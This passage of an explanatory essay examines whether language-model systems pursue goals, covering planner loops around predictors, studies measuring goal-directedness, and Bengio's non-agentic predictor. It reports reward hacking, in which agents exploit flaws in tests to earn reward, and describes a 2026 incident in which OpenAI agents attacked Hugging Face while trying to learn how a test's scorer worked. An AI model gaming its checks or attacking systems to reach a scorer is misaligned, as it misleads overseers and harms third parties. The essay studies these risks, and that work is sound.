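2. A program asks the language model to list things one could do in the present situation.
3. For each action, the program asks what would happen and how many paperclips there would be.
4. The program repeats this for sequences of actions, exploring the promising ones further, and picks the first action of the best sequence.
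5. The language model breaks that action into smaller steps and translates them into code or keystrokes, which the computer carries out.
6. The language model summarises the results, and the cycle starts again from the new situation.

If P(o | a) is the model's probability for outcome o after action a, and R(o) is the value the goal assigns to that outcome, the program chooses the action with the largest

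Q(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × R(o)

Suppose the system has $100 and two options. The language model supplies the predictions in the second column, and the goal determines the rest.

| Action | Model's prediction | Average number of paperclips | Chance of at least 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from a shop | 4,000 with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 3,600 | 0 |
| Buy wire and a machine | 10,000 with probability 0.3, otherwise none | 3,000 | 0.3 |

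A program designed to get as many paperclips as possible on average will order from the shop. If its owner instead needs at least 5,000 for a contract, the program will buy the machine. The language model makes the same predictions in both cases and has no preference between the plans.

Gao presented this as a thought experiment. GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting events, and the idea depended on larger models being better at it. He also left open whether such models could ever predict the effects of their own outputs, the possibility that had troubled Steven Byrnes.

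### Where the goal resides

Most agents built from language models today use a simpler loop than Gao's. A user writes a goal in the prompt, and the model generates a step, such as opening a file or searching the web. An ordinary program carries out the step and adds the step and its result to the prompt. The model then generates another step from the goal, the earlier steps and their results, and the loop continues until the model generates a message that the task is finished.

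In Gao's design the goal is in the scoring rule, outside the model. In the simpler loop the goal is a line of text, and if the user replaces it, the same network works toward something else. One forum commenter argued that a pocket calculator inside a machine that maximises something is a tool, but the machine as a whole is not. David Chalmers had likewise suggested assessing the larger systems that GPT-3 might drive. Arguments about power-seeking apply to those systems if they choose actions for their outcomes, even if one component has no goal.

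Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* about how a network uses a goal in its prompt. They studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that writes computer programs, using prompts that listed two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier in the text, whose combined output indicated which job the model would do next. When they took this output from three tokens before the model started a job, fed it into a second run of the model and asked what operation was under way, they got a correct description at least 90 per cent of the time. When they copied the output into a program in a different language, the model usually carried out the same job in that language, so the output concerns what to do more than which words to write.

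It also lasted while the model wrote the code for the job. This is puzzling because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot keep passing an internal state from token to token. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the goal in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and does what remains. An experiment supports this: when they changed, in the middle of a job, what the heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different job.

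So the goal is fairly literally in the prompt, at least for small coding tasks. The model was trained to follow instructions, so the result may not hold for a base model like GPT-3. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that models of this size do not reliably keep pursuing a goal when something gets in the way. Whether it would keep going is what one would most want to know about a dangerous agent.

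### Training on whole tasks

Training can also put a goal into the weights. Laboratories now use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, in which the reward may come only at the end. Suppose a coding agent takes 40 steps to repair a program and receives a reward if the program then passes its tests. The reward reinforces even early steps, such as reading an error log, that helped only by making later steps possible. Byrnes's reasons for expecting a predictor not to steer therefore no longer apply.

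Such training strengthens whatever behavior passes the tests, which may differ from what the user asked for. If the model can exploit a flaw in a test, doing so earns the same reward as a real repair. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their makers wanted docile tools. It also argues that the laboratories are trying to build agents anyway because customers want them. The second claim is plainly true and is much what Branwen predicted, but the first needs to be tested with measurements.

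### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that fails at a task may not be trying, or it may be trying and not be good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

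Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and the model's abilities would allow 17. If it builds a tower of 16 centimetres, it scores 0.5, because it achieved half the improvement over random choice that it was capable of. A model with weaker abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. In one task, a model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by about 10 per cent, so it needed several readings to be sure which blocks were tallest. The researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height, then used its typical errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully during the full task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of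 similar height, sometimes with random mishaps and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added.

They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the models still didn't use their full abilities.

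These results count against the idea that a capable language model automatically uses its full ability to pursue a goal. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring because of a competing aim from that training, rather than a lack of aims. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which are the most shaped by reinforcement learning, because these models kept making up the environment's replies.

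In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes, one square at a time, toward a goal square. Its moves got worse in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping start and finish, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. It still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs when there was no door and the key was useless. The researchers suspect that this comes from training text in which keys usually mean progress in a game.

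They then trained a small separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It produced a blurred map that put the model and the goal roughly in the right places. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map, so many of the mistakes looked like sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. They could also read some of the model's next few moves from its internal activity before it made them. However, altering that activity did not reliably change the moves, so it is not certain that the model was using the map.

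Both studies leave room for disagreement about what they measured. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that purely behavioural tests fail when a goal is vague or several agents are involved. Mazes and blocks are simple enough to avoid both problems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

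This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning goals. Attacking the company was useful only as a means to something else, a pattern that Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted and that nobody had seen in GPT-3. The incident also makes the half-hearted tower-building of early 2025 a poor guide to later models. It does not establish where the motive came from. Training that rewarded high scores would explain the preoccupation with the scorer, but the prompts and the setting may have contributed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such misbehaviour traces back to particular reinforcement learning.

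### Barak's forklift

None of this shows that such agents get their intelligence from having goals. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that most of it does not come from goals, and compared intelligence to physical strength. He is much weaker than a champion weightlifter, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. That strength belongs to the driver and the forklift together, and the forklift has no goals.

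Barak thought GPT models were the first systems that might do the same for intelligence. Developers adapt and fine-tune them, but in 2023 the vast majority of the computing still went into learning to continue text. In a forum discussion of Branwen's essay, he put the share at 99.9 per cent for models like GPT-3.5 and called the rest a light adapter. He did not deny that agents would be useful, but he argued that it is hard to beat prediction on fixed data as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He therefore expected specialisation, with agents getting most of their intelligence from a large predictor that other agents could also use.

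In Barak's comparison, the driver of the forklift may be a human or another AI. He expected many agents with competing aims to use the same kind of predictor, which would make it less likely that a single agent dominates. He wrote that this situation is different, though it might not be safer.

The comparison is a good account of where ability comes from. DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero, in which rewards greatly improved a base model that could already solve some of the problems, is at least compatible with it. The comparison is less useful for judging risk, because a small part of a system can determine what the whole system does. Paul Christiano made this point about fine-tuning with rewards and loops like Gao's, writing that both bring back the classic dangers even if the vast majority of the computing goes into prediction. The figure of 99.9 per cent also describes models from before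 laboratories relied so heavily on reinforcement learning, and it may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

If Barak is right, though, developers have more freedom than Branwen's essay suggests. They could keep the predictor and be very careful about what they attach to it.

### A scientist that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has built a research programme on that possibility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

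*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes requirements for training a model without goals. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs on the evidence, and the loss must be lowest for that answer alone. The design also forbids any training signal that favours a predictor because of what happens after people use its answers, including in the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. For example, a laboratory might train a model purely on fixed text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, then release whichever version users came back to most often. That choice would reward influence on users even though the loss function did not.

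The rule makes Byrnes's condition stricter and easier to check. But it still describes the best possible result of training, and any real network will fall somewhat short of that, so mesa-optimisers remain a worry.

A more practical difficulty is that some predictions can cause what they predict. Suppose customers will empty a bank if a trusted AI announces that the bank will probably fail. If the AI announces a 5 per cent chance of failure, they leave their money in and the chance is 5 per cent, but if it announces 95 per cent, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 95 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, so an AI that was free to pick one would be choosing how likely the bank was to fail.

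*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains how Bengio's programme deals with this. The predictor answers questions in which somebody else has already fixed the announcement, such as what happens if the AI says 5 per cent, or if it says 95. Each question has one correct answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose. A separate part, the scaffold, decides which announcement to release. Under the programme, the scaffold should follow criteria that people have written down in advance and that others can audit.

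That makes the decision visible, but somebody still has to make it. A participant in a forum debate about such systems thought this was unavoidable, and argued that an oracle whose answers people act on is as much an agent as any other system. Branwen had made a similar point about route-finding programs, which only give advice but can worsen a city's traffic when thousands of drivers follow it. Another participant replied that an AI that only writes a plan is much less worrying than one running in a loop. This seems right as long as somebody reads the plan critically, since a person can refuse a step that an automatic program would carry out.

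Bengio's design does not settle whether people will keep reading the predictor's output themselves, which is the question Branwen raised about speed and cost. A more honest predictor would also be a better world model for Gao's paperclip planner. The rules about training apply to whoever builds the predictor. They do not stop a user from asking it what would happen after each of a thousand actions and having a program carry out the one that scores best.
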